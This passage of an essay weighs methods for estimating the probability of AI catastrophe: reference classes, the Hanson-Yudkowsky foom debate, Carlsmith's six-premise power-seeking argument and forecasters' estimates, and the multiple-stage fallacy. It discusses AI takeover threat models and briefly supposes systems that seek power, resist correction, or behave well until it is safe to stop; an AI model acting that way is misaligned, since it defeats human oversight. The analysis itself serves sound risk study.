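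Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that versions of it arise not only for frequentists, who define probability as how often something happens in a class of cases, but also for other accounts of probability. These include the subjectivist account, on which a probability is a person's degree of confidence. Someone who says that a 1% chance of AI catastrophe feels right still has to explain why, and the explanation will usually involve comparing AI to something else.

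*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025), a paper in the philosophy of science, argues that statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem for someone making predictions about a great many individuals at once. The same tools can't settle which class is right for a single individual. An insurer with a million customers can therefore manage without knowing the one true probability for the marathon runner. An AI catastrophe would be a single case, so the tools don't offer the same help there.

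AI belongs to a great many classes too, and anyone who asks for "the base rate" has to choose among them first.

### Past scares and displaced species

People who doubt the danger of AI sometimes compare it with the year 2000 problem. Programmers had stored years as two digits, and experts warned that computers running banks, power stations and aircraft might fail when 99 became 00. The comparison is attractive because competent engineers had found a real flaw and could explain how it would cause harm, yet very little went wrong.

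Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing the Y2K bug before 2000, so the quiet New Year may show that the warning worked. Sceptics reply that countries that did much less also had few failures. A bigger difference from AI is that the bug had a known date, engineers knew how to correct it, and it couldn't do anything to stop them. People worried about AI fear a system that responds to attempts to correct it, and for which nobody has a fix as dependable as adding two digits to the year.

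The worried group in the 2023 study preferred the comparison with displaced species, which emphasises the gap in ability that worries them. Humans wiped out mammoths because they wanted meat and land, not because they hated them, and the mammoths couldn't stop them. Even the sceptics thought the comparison would apply eventually. Rosenberg and colleagues asked when, if ever, AI would have as much power relative to humans as humans had relative to other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 among the worried and 2450 among the sceptics.

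Mammoths, however, did not design humans, test them or decide which ones to keep. Evolution also shaped humans to compete for food and territory, whereas AI systems get whatever goals they have from training. How reassuring these differences are depends on how well developers can control what training produces, which is a technical question. Even among cases like this one, the base rate is unclear. Humans wiped out many large mammals, but rats and cattle are very numerous, though they don't always live well. Many of the extinctions also took centuries or longer, so a person could accept the comparison and still doubt that anything so drastic would happen by 2100.

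### The Industrial Revolution

The economist Robin Hanson prefers to compare advanced AI with the few occasions when growth became much faster. In a 2008 post, *Outside View of Singularity*, he lists four: the appearance of animal brains about 600 million years ago, of humans about 2 million years ago, of farming about 10,000 years ago and of industry about 200 years ago. He makes the same case in an article for IEEE Spectrum, *Economics Of The Singularity*. He sees history as a series of abrupt jumps in the growth rate, and thinks another may be near.

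By Hanson's figures, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the population of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years, and that of farmers doubled every 860 years. The industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. Dividing each doubling time by the next gives speed-ups of about 148, 267 and 57 times. Another jump in that range would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. Hanson forecast a doubling time of a week to a month, but three jumps give little basis for choosing between the two ranges.

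An economy that doubled every month would bring enormous upheaval, but Hanson did not expect one AI "in some basement" to take over the world. The groups that started each new era seem to have gained a smaller advantage over everyone else each time. Britain began the Industrial Revolution but didn't gain much on the rest of Western Europe, because other countries traded with it and could copy its ideas. Western Europe as a whole gained a lot on the rest of the world, though, so this precedent might not reassure people in the countries it colonised.

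A reader who commented on the post saw two differences between AI and these precedents. Farming put nobody out of work, and workers replaced by industrial machines could move to other jobs, whereas AI could take over most of the economy. Farming and industrial methods were also hard to keep secret, but a company can keep an AI system's code on its own server. Both differences would let whoever leads in AI gain more than Britain did. A more basic difference is that steam engines replaced muscle and left people to decide what to do with them, while AI may make such decisions itself.

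### Ordinary technologies that spread slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) makes the fullest case for a calmer comparison. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool, and they reject the idea of it as a separate species or a highly autonomous superintelligence. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples. They use the phrase to describe current AI, to predict what AI will be like in the foreseeable future and to recommend how to treat it.

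Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on the difference between inventing something and using it. In slides on their essay, Narayanan separates the invention of a method, such as a language model, from the products people build with it and from the changes people then make in how they work. A sudden improvement in models therefore needn't have sudden effects. He and Kapoor looked at about 50 ways institutions use predictions about individuals, in areas such as criminal justice and insurance, and found that most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Safety was a major reason. A tool for predicting sepsis, for example, had seemed accurate in its developer's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

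Learning can be slow for the same reason. AlphaZero, a program that learns games by playing against itself, became better than any human at chess within hours. Self-driving cars took over two decades, because they can't learn by crashing repeatedly on public roads. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar limits wherever AI has to learn from costly experiments on people or organisations. They also warn against mistaking quick uptake for deep change. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

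The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster progress, replied later in 2025 with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group argues that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious users, when the boldest ones set the pace. Hospitals were slow to buy sepsis predictors, but in one survey 76% of doctors said they used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without institutional approval. People can use a language model much as they would a human assistant, so they have less to reorganise than when electricity arrived. The group also points out that a teenager learns to drive in a few months. If people can learn that quickly, the two-decade wait for self-driving cars reflects how inefficiently past AI systems learned, and future systems might do better. Sceptics could answer that the teenager has already spent sixteen years learning how the physical world works.

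The AI Futures Project also objects to how Narayanan and Kapoor dismiss the species comparison. Narayanan and Kapoor say that nobody can rank species on a single scale of intelligence, and that the thing to study is power, the ability to change one's surroundings. The group replies with a half-joking 2017 paper that uses the same reasoning to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human. It is hard to say whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet certainly is.

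Much of this dispute depends on where the danger would come from. Narayanan and Kapoor think that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, so they find the history of electricity informative. The AI Futures Project thinks that the use of AI by AI companies, governments and armed forces matters most. An AI company could use its own systems to build better ones long before the average office had changed its habits, and we could then learn very little from how offices adopted computers. A later reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. Gradual change is compatible with either account, since the AI Futures Project also expects smooth growth, though very steep.

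In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson treats whether AI is normal as the fundamental question in the debate. If he is right, much of the debate is about which reference class to put AI in.

### The weights do the work

An obvious response is to use several classes and average them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that past technology scares suggest a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe and displaced species suggest 20%. One common way to combine such numbers is to average the logarithms of the odds. If w is the weight on displaced species, then:

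ln(odds) = (1 − w) × ln(0.001 / 0.999) + w × ln(0.2 / 0.8)

The two logarithms are −6.91 and −1.39. With equal weights their average is −4.15, which means odds of about 0.016, or a probability of 1.6%. The table shows three choices of weight, with an ordinary average of the two probabilities for comparison.

| Weight on displaced species | Average of log odds | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.3% | 4.1% |
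| 50% | 1.6% | 10% |
| 80% | 7.7% | 16% |

When a forecaster averages log odds, raising the weight on displaced species from 20% to 80% multiplies the probability by about 25. Each extra ten points multiplies the odds by 1.7. A forecaster who gave displaced species a weight of about 3% would get 0.12%, the sceptics' median in the 2023 study. Two people could therefore agree on every historical fact and on both base rates, yet reach very different probabilities because they chose different weights.

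The method of averaging also matters. An ordinary average makes sense for someone who thinks one of the two comparisons is right but doesn't know which. On that view, a 20% chance that the species comparison is right already contributes four percentage points to the estimate. Averaging log odds suits someone who thinks both comparisons are imperfect guides to the same number. With this method, if a new piece of evidence has the same likelihood ratio for both comparisons, the forecaster gets the same result whether they combine the numbers before or after updating on it. With an ordinary average, this is true only if the forecaster also revises the weights.

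A weather forecaster can decide how much weight to give each of several models by checking how accurate they were over thousands of days. Comparisons of AI with species or with other technologies can't be tested this way, because there are no earlier arrivals of superhuman machines to check them against. Forecasters have to weight these comparisons by judging which similarities matter.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky

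Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in late 2008, on a blog they shared. The posts appear in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, where "foom" means that an AI improves its own abilities extremely fast. Both thought that machine intelligence would have an almost unprecedented impact and would more likely than not arrive within a century. They disagreed about how likely a single system was to go suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1%, and understood Yudkowsky to put it above 10%.

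Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which plans to privately develop tools that are very good at improving one another, then suddenly dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. The nearest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people make better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart then lost most of his funding and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, and saw no reason to expect a self-improving AI to be an exception.

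Yudkowsky found it "flabbergasting" that anyone would compare a mouse with a self-improving AI. He thought the right method depends on the problem. Engineers could plot the path of the first moon rocket before launch because they could predict precisely how each part would behave. For homework and construction projects, he thought the outside view does better. But when something new changes the underlying causes, he thought the outside view also fails, and forecasters should fall back on what he called the weak inside view, which means thinking through the causes and drawing only loose, qualitative conclusions, and only where the arguments strongly favor one side.

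Yudkowsky's example was Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips. Someone could extend the trend for a few more years without knowing why it held. But human engineers produced it, so extending it into a world where the engineers are minds running a million times faster means assuming that the cause can change completely without changing the effect. Yudkowsky was sure progress would speed up in such a world, though he didn't claim to know by how much.

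Hanson thought this contrast between surface trends and deep causes was false. He said everyone uses abstractions to understand new things, and the useful question is which ones suit the purpose. A hammer's colour and texture don't affect the cost of transporting it, but they matter a lot to someone who wants to hang it on a wall. His own abstractions came from the study of economic growth, where thousands of researchers had tested them for decades, while Yudkowsky had largely developed his own. Hanson therefore thought it was up to Yudkowsky to make the case for them, which applies default scepticism to a method of reasoning.

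Yudkowsky answered that grouping brains, farming, industry and AI into one class already depends on a theory about what they have in common, so anyone who uses the class has taken an inside view without admitting it. This is the reference class problem again, and it seems hard to avoid. But the two men's positions still aren't equal, because economists had at least tried out their theory on many other cases, and nobody had done that with a theory of self-improving minds.

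Both made substantial concessions. Hanson gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that his historical series would not continue roughly as before. His estimate of under 1% for a sudden takeover therefore can't have come from the series alone. He must also have thought a sudden takeover unlikely (below 4%, on his own numbers) even if the pattern broke. Yudkowsky argued that no one could have predicted the origin of life from earlier trends, but admitted that he probably wouldn't have guessed it either. He also couldn't think of a historical case where his method had conflicted with extrapolation, so there was no record of which is right when they disagree.

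The main question between Yudkowsky and Hanson is still open, but both also made predictions on side issues. A later review, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, judged that Hanson had probably done a little better on these, depending on how one weighs the topics. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson's view of intelligence would be affected by examples of large single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, or by evidence of important differences in design between human and other primate brains. Those are questions about causes, and answering them would help to decide how useful the Industrial Revolution is as a comparison for AI.

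### "Outside view" as a way to end an argument

In a 2010 post, Yudkowsky complained about how people had started to use the term "outside view". A commenter known as taw had dismissed the idea of an intelligence explosion by classing it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly never come true. Hanson classed it with past growth transitions. If forced to choose, Yudkowsky would have picked the origin of life and the change from natural selection to human design, and concluded that anyone who expects things to go on as before will look absurdly cautious. He called this exchange of rival comparison classes "reference class tennis". Whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that it resembled their favourite precedent.

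Yudkowsky objected even more to people who treated the outside view as a reason to stop listening. Hanson had written that people usually justify an inside view with excuses about why their case is exceptional, and that they like showing off what they know. Yudkowsky thought this made any further argument look like vanity. Evidence that students should ignore their own plans for finishing homework does not show that anyone should ignore arguments about what happens inside a self-improving machine.

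Hanson replied in the comments that the complaint was unfair and that he had spent more time on Yudkowsky's arguments than almost anyone. He described inside and outside views as the ends of a continuum, with outside views using features that many people already know to be useful, and inside views using more specialised ideas and longer chains of inference. Another reader pointed out that someone can predict that a certain kind of argument will be weak and still be willing to hear it. That seems right, and it is a better defence of Hanson than of taw.

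The same comments contain an example of reference class tennis. Hanson thought the obvious reference class for predicting whether aliens would be dangerous was previous contacts between peoples. Yudkowsky asked why it wasn't just as obvious to notice that those contacts grew more peaceful as technology advanced, extend the trend, and predict extremely peaceful aliens.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked on the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, went further in *Taboo "Outside View"*, an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk. He had once urged people to use the outside view far more. After hundreds of conversations, he recommended that they stop using the phrase. It had originally meant reference class forecasting, but he had heard people use it for all of the following:

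- extending a trend;
- averaging the results of several methods;
- adjusting a guess to correct for a suspected bias;
- deferring to experts, markets or received opinion;
- distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction;
- starting from a low prior, even one that came from plain intuition.

Kokotajlo thinks each of these methods has its uses, but he objects to people citing the good record of reference class forecasting to support methods that nobody has tested in the same way. Someone who says "On the outside view, this seems unlikely" might have a data set, or might just find the idea weird. He guessed that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" involved reference classes. The meaning of "inside view" had broadened in the same way, and one well-known model of when AI would arrive appeared on both his list of things people call the outside view and his list of things they call the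 inside view.

He would rather people named the method they are using, so that others can ask the right question about it, such as why a trend should continue or how good the experts being deferred to are. He also distinguishes analogies from reference classes, since an analogy can rest on a handful of loosely similar cases. By that standard, the year 2000 problem, the fate of the mammoths and Hanson's growth transitions are analogies. The history of how technologies spread is closer to a real reference class, but for the speed of adoption, and it contains no human extinctions.

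Some readers thought banning the term "outside view" went too far, because asking how similar cases had turned out often improved their own guesses. Kokotajlo would still let them ask this, as long as they said which cases they meant.

### Forecasting something that has never happened before

When an event would be the first of its kind, reference classes are most useful for parts of the question. Many precedents show how long companies take to adopt a new tool, how often big engineering projects run late and how governments respond to new hazards. Someone who expects developers to finish a difficult safety programme in two years, just before they need it, should remember Kahneman's curriculum, and anyone who expects every company to replace its staff within months should look at how long earlier technologies took. These comparisons can correct over-optimism or alarm about a particular step,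 but they can't be multiplied into a reliable probability of catastrophe, because some steps, such as whether a more capable system would obey, have no close precedent.

A forecaster can always get an estimate by widening the comparison class until it contains enough cases, for example by counting every century humanity has survived. The wider the class, the more the estimate depends on assuming that AI's differences from the other cases don't matter, and counting past cases can't establish that.

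Deciding how much weight to give each precedent requires the inside view. An account of causes can identify the features that make one precedent better than another, such as whether AI systems act on goals of their own, whether they resist correction, and whether one developer can keep a large lead. Researchers can study all of these before any catastrophe, and what they find should change the weights. Electricity would be a better guide than the extinction of the mammoths if AI systems reliably remained tools, but a worse one if they began to pursue aims that nobody gave them and to hide it.

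But an inside view of this sort doesn't easily yield a percentage. Yudkowsky said his own supported only loose, qualitative conclusions, so a figure such as 10% or 20% also has to rest on a good deal of judgement. The engineers behind the first moon rocket could do better because they understood its parts, and an inside view of AI may improve as researchers learn more about how the systems work. Until then it remains a chain of plausible steps. Hanson originally preferred the outside view because people forget how quickly errors accumulate along such a chain, so how far anyone should rely on an inside view depends on how many steps it has and how they fit together.

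## Trust in long explicit arguments

An argument can be persuasive at every step and still be wrong, and people differ in how much they discount arguments for that reason. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, sometimes found no flaw in a person's reasoning and still gave it little weight. In 2014 he explained why in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, which distinguishes two ways of reaching a decision.

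A sequence thinker uses a single model of the world. They break a decision into key questions, make a best guess at each, and accept the conclusion that follows. A cluster thinker looks at the decision from several perspectives, such as an explicit calculation, expert opinion and how similar plans have turned out. They weigh the conclusions each perspective supports, limiting the influence of any perspective that could easily be badly wrong.

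Karnofsky imagines choosing between Charity A, which vaccinates children, and Charity B, which does research that might one day help people colonise space. The sequence thinker estimates how many lives each saves per dollar, then discounts the estimates. They halve A's estimate because its costs and evidence may be worse than they look, and halve it again for doubts about the organisation, which leaves a quarter. They cut B's by 95% because the calculation is speculative, then by a further 75%, 80% and 95% in turn for doubts about the organisation, expert opinion and the track record of such charities, which leaves 1/8,000. B still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times A's, and it easily could be, since so many people might someday live in space.

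The cluster thinker does the same calculations but counts B's enormous figure as one uncertain point in its favour. They choose A because it has several points in its favour that they feel fairly sure of. Karnofsky calls this "sandboxing" the uncertain perspective. A shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is 10 times as promising. He also wants firmer support for arguments with stranger practical implications.

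Karnofsky gives several reasons to prefer cluster thinking for decisions. One weak or missing step can ruin a sequence of reasoning. Hanson had argued for cryonics, freezing the dead in the hope that future technology can revive them, with ten propositions that he thought were each 50% to 80% likely. Multiplying these gives a probability between 0.1% and 11%. If one proposition's true probability was 1 in 100,000, or if Hanson forgot an equally unlikely condition, that estimate is far too high. Karnofsky adds that good forecasting systems usually combine several models and don't let an outlier dominate. He also asks readers to imagine a drunk person who reasons that jumping from a height is an excellent idea. Checking each step wouldn't help, because the person would still be drunk while checking.

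But Karnofsky thinks the world needs more sequence thinking, because an explicit chain of reasoning shows other people exactly where they disagree and can lead to true conclusions that conventional wisdom would have ruled out at the start. In his experience, sequence thinkers ask naive questions about a new subject but eventually understand it more deeply than cluster thinkers, who begin with sensible opinions and improve less. He had also been wrong to resist some explicit chains of reasoning, including arguments about the most worrying global catastrophes, which he had taken for naive logic until he learned how much research lay behind them.

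Cluster thinking has its own weakness, because nobody can easily inspect the weights it gives to different perspectives. Expert opinion, the track record and a sense of what is normal may look like three perspectives when they are one reaction to a strange idea, counted three times. Karnofsky advises people arguing with a cluster thinker to make their case less uncertain, since it isn't enough to point out that nobody has found a mistake in it. They could, for example, show that a quite different line of reasoning reaches the same conclusion.

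### Shrinking a rough estimate

Karnofsky had made a more mathematical case in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). His example was BeerAdvocate, a website that ranked beers as if each had ten extra reviews at 3.66 stars, the site's average. A beer with three five-star reviews therefore scored 3.97, and one with a hundred scored 4.88. The more evidence the site had about a beer, the further its score could move from the average.

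Karnofsky suggested treating estimates of how much good an action does in the same way. Suppose that both the prior and the error in the estimate follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve). Then the best guess is an average of the two, each weighted by one over its variance, the square of its standard deviation:

adjusted value = (prior / σ₁² + estimate / σ₂²) / (1 / σ₁² + 1 / σ₂²)

where σ₁ is the standard deviation of the prior and σ₂ that of the estimate's error. Say that experience suggests a typical action is worth 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and someone calculates that a new one is worth 10. If the error in the calculation has a standard deviation of 0.5, the adjusted value is 8. If it is 1, the adjusted value is 5, and if it is 10, the adjusted value is only 0.1.

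This gives a way to resist what philosophers call Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to harm an unimaginable number of people if refused. If a claim has size X and its error is also about X, the formula gives X / (X² + 1), which gets smaller as the threat gets larger. This works only if the error grows as fast as the claim and the bell curve makes enormous values practically impossible. Someone who thinks a few actions do thousands of times more good than most might apply the formula to the logarithm of the value instead. If the prior and the estimate are then each uncertain by a factor of 10, a claim of a million shrinks only to about a thousand.

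Karnofsky was criticizing the claim that reducing extinction risk must be the best use of money because "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough. A 20% chance of an AI catastrophe isn't tiny, so it is not a Pascal's mugging. But the formula still suggests that someone who began at 0.1% and then read an argument for 20% should end up in between, nearer to whichever figure is more reliable. It doesn't supply the starting figure. BeerAdvocate's rankings changed dramatically when it cut the number of imaginary reviews, and Karnofsky saw no obvious average to use even for a deworming charity. Choosing an average for AI again requires choosing comparison cases.

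### Six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, is the best-known attempt to turn the worry about AI into an explicit chain of reasoning. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and they understand the world well enough to see how gaining or losing power over people would affect those plans.

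People worried about AI risk fear that a planning system would find power useful for almost any objective. A nuclear meltdown does terrible damage, but the contamination has no goals. A planning system with the wrong objective might try to spread, and might be better at spreading than people are at containing it.

Carlsmith splits the path to existential catastrophe from AI into six premises about what will happen by 2070, and estimates the probability of each assuming the earlier ones are true. His estimates multiply to about 5%. He defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically have, so people might survive one.

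Good Judgment, the forecasting company that grew out of Tetlock and Mellers's project, asked superforecasters to review the same premises. Carlsmith describes the results as of May 2023 in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The forecaster Eli Lifland gave his own estimates in *Eli’s review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

| Premise (by 2070, assuming those above it) | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 | Lifland |
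|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 80% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% | 75% |
| 4. Some of them seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 90% |
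| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% | 80% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 95% |
| All six multiplied | 5% | 0.2% | 30% |

Lifland and Carlsmith assign the same probabilities to the first and last premises. On the other four, Lifland's figures are between 1.1 and 2 times as high, which makes his overall estimate six times as high. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his own overall estimate to more than 10%. He had warned from the start that the numbers were unstable. With low and high guesses for each premise, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

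The superforecasters' probabilities for the first three premises multiply to 42%, compared with 21% for Carlsmith, so their greater optimism comes entirely from the last three. Carlsmith thinks the sixth premise, which asks how bad a permanent AI takeover would be, is largely a question of ethics, and he is less inclined to defer to forecasters on that. Using his 95% for that premise would raise the product of the superforecasters' six probabilities only to 0.5%.

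The biggest gap is at the fifth premise, that AI failures causing a trillion dollars of damage would grow until humans lost control. Carlsmith's figure there is eight times the superforecasters'. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and damage of that size is still a long way from the end of human control. Carlsmith says people might recover by recalling products, passing laws, signing treaties or banning whole classes of system, much as nuclear accidents led countries to build fewer reactors. But he thinks recovery could fail if AI improved very quickly, cautious developers lost out to reckless ones, or misaligned systems behaved well until it was safe for them to stop.

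The probability of this premise also depends on the others. Carlsmith expects smaller failures to come first, so if power-seeking AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, people have probably had warnings and not done enough about them. One reader expects a shock that big to finally make governments act, while another concludes that they won't, since they didn't do enough after earlier warnings. Estimates for this premise can therefore be as far apart as 5% and 80%.

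Carlsmith moved his estimate only somewhat towards the superforecasters'. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, their record on distant questions was less proven, and he already knew that many thoughtful people put the risk lower than he did. But he recognised that he couldn't ignore their forecasts entirely, because if higher estimates would have made him more confident, lower ones had to make him less so.

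AI has advanced so much since 2021 that some readers may now treat the first premise as certain. If they keep the other probabilities unchanged, Carlsmith's product rises to 7.9% and the superforecasters' to 0.26%, so most of the disagreement remains.

### Must many things go wrong, or many go right?

If extinction requires ten things to go wrong, each with an independent 80% chance, the chance of extinction is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If survival instead requires ten things to go right, each with the same independent chance, the chance of survival is about 11% and the chance of extinction is about 89%.

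Sceptics tend to describe AI risk in the first way and the most worried people in the second. In *Eli's review*, Lifland says that Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, had objected to Carlsmith's structure on these grounds. Lifland makes a similar complaint. He thinks people should ask how likely humanity is to reach the equivalent of a winning position in a board game, perhaps a state in which nobody can deploy a dangerous system, instead of asking how likely one chain of events is to end in disaster.

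Carlsmith replied to Lifland that the chance of a good outcome depends on many other things, including human misuse of AI and risks that have nothing to do with AI. He had also reversed his own argument, so that each line gave the chance of avoiding the danger. Because he kept the numbers consistent, the result was necessarily about a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. The chances of survival and extinction must add up to one, so the framing can't change the right answer, but it can change which mistakes people are likely to make.

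But one framing may still fit the facts better. If 20 developers each had an independent 5% chance of losing control of a dangerous system, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did. If one failure would be enough to end human control, many things must go right, and the worried description fits better. If people could contain most failures, many developers could fail without catastrophe, and the sceptics' description fits better. The choice between the descriptions therefore depends on the same disagreement as the fifth premise.

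A single step in an argument can also hold for any of several reasons. According to MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), AI that can do science could have many advantages over people, such as speed or mathematical ability, and any one of them might be enough for it to outperform people quickly. Someone who doubts each advantage separately may therefore still have to accept the step.

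Counting routes can exaggerate a risk, though, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out. If there are ten independent routes and a person gives each a modest-sounding 10%, the chance that at least one occurs is 65%. If the right figure for each is 2%, the chance is only 18%. A list of things that must go right has the same problem. In *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a fictional dialogue, the pessimist says that two dozen things might change once AI becomes too powerful to correct, and that people can't prepare for them all on the first try. The other character asks whether this is the same trick that pessimists deride when sceptics use it.

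### When multiplying goes wrong

The trick got its name from an election forecast. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver, whose forecasting Karnofsky had held up as an example of combining many views, gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each one, and six 50% chances multiplied together come to 1.6%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. A 50% chance of passing each of the remaining two would have given him a 25% chance of the nomination, but prediction markets gave him 75%.

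In *Multiple stage fallacy*, Yudkowsky accepts that a low estimate in 2015 might have been reasonable, since Trump's success surprised many people. He thinks Silver's likelier mistake was to assume that Trump, after passing four stages, would still have only an even chance at each of the others. Silver should have considered how passing those four would change his view of what sort of candidate Trump was.

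Multiplying the probabilities of an argument's steps can greatly understate the chance of its conclusion when the steps are correlated. Suppose an outcome needs five steps, and there are two equally likely kinds of world. In one, each step has a 90% chance of happening, and in the other, each has a 10% chance. Each step looks 50% likely at the outset, and multiplying those five figures gives 3%. The true chance is (0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵) / 2, or about 30%. If the first step happens, the world with the 90% chances becomes far more probable, so the later steps become more likely too. The correct probabilities to multiply, each assuming the earlier steps have happened, are 50%, 82%, 89%, 90% and 90%.

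Those figures for the later steps might sound overconfident to someone who has to imagine the earlier steps instead of watching them happen. Yudkowsky thinks people in this position rarely adjust their estimates enough. He also thinks people may treat a step as essential when there is another way round it, and that they tend to avoid probabilities near 0 or 1, so a long enough list of steps can make almost anything look unlikely. He says he has never used the method and calls it "a doomed methodology".

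Jeff Kaufman had estimated his chance of revival through cryonics by multiplying the probabilities of successive steps, and Yudkowsky had called the result "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that his probabilities had been conditional all along, that he could see only one likely route to revival, and that he had wanted cryonics to work. He agreed that it is hard to take several imagined surprises into account, and that this is a reason to take such predictions less seriously. But he noted that businesses use the same method to predict how many people will become customers, estimating the share who pass each step, and said this does much better than guessing the final number outright. Yudkowsky had offered two examples of the method failing, one of which concerned a distant future event, and Kaufman asked for more.

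People can also fail to multiply when they should. A burglar with a 90% chance of opening each of ten unrelated locks will open them all only 35% of the time, which is lower than many people would guess. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (van Gelder, 2016) suggests that Yudkowsky's point may help explain this mistake. In ordinary life, getting past one obstacle is often a sign that someone will get past the next, so people may expect the same of unrelated locks.

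Multiplying the probabilities of an argument's steps is sound when every step is necessary and each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. It works best when there are data for each step, such as customer data. Carlsmith's argument does not fully meet the first condition, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe without all six premises being true. He therefore calls his 5% estimate a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two. To check whether the number of steps had distorted his answer, he tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. He admits this is a weak check, since he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

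The superforecasters' answers are a hint that the bias is real. When asked directly about all six premises together, they gave 1%, five times the product of their separate answers. However, the separate figures are medians, and the product of medians doesn't have to equal the median for the whole, since the forecaster in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on the next. Even a fivefold correction would leave them well below Carlsmith's estimate. A direct guess isn't necessarily more accurate, because people often judge a detailed story to be more probable than one of its parts, and putting a number on each part is a good way to catch that.

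### An argument that may itself be wrong

Even perfect multiplication gives the right answer only if the argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied this problem in safety reports for particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. Let t be a reader's trust that an argument is sound, a the risk it implies if so, and b the risk the reader would assume if it turned out to be flawed. The reader's overall estimate should be:

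risk = t × a + (1 − t) × b

A safety report might put the risk of disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that its reasoning is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is, the overall risk is about one in a million, nearly all of it from the possibility of a mistake. That possibility matters most when the original estimate is extremely low, because almost any other estimate would be higher.

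An argument for AI risk usually has the reverse pattern, with a high estimate and a low fallback. Suppose a chain implies a 20% chance of catastrophe if it is sound, and the reader would otherwise assume 0.1%. A reader who gives the argument a 50% chance of being sound ends up at about 10%, while one who gives it a 2% chance ends up at about 0.5%. Their estimates differ by a factor of 20, even though they agree on what the argument implies and on the fallback.

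The formula also shows how much distrust a very low estimate requires. The sceptics' median in the 2023 study was 0.12%. To reach that figure, a reader can give at most 0.6% trust to an argument that puts the risk at 20%, even if they think the risk would otherwise be zero. If they trust it more than that, they must think that a sound version of the argument implies much less than 20%. This is a different objection, to the numbers in the steps, and the superforecasters' figures for Carlsmith's last three premises are an example.

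Each of Carlsmith's probabilities already allows for the premise being false, so reducing his 5% again merely because the argument has six steps would count the same doubt twice. Any further doubt has to concern something the six figures leave out, such as a confused concept or a consideration nobody has thought of. Carlsmith has some doubts of this kind. His scenario feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that visions of this sort are usually wrong. Also, most of the people he discusses it with are friends and colleagues who already worry about it. He tried to allow for both points in his estimates.

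### What could justify 50%, or 2%?

Small chances of a hidden flaw in each step can add up quickly. If a flaw in any of six steps would ruin an argument, and flaws are independent and equally likely in each step, then 50% trust in the argument implies an 11% chance of a flaw in each step. Trust of 2% implies a 48% chance in each, which is a harsh judgement on an argument that many critics have examined. Such low trust is easier to defend if the reader suspects one large mistake that affects every step, such as thinking of AI systems as agents with objectives at all.

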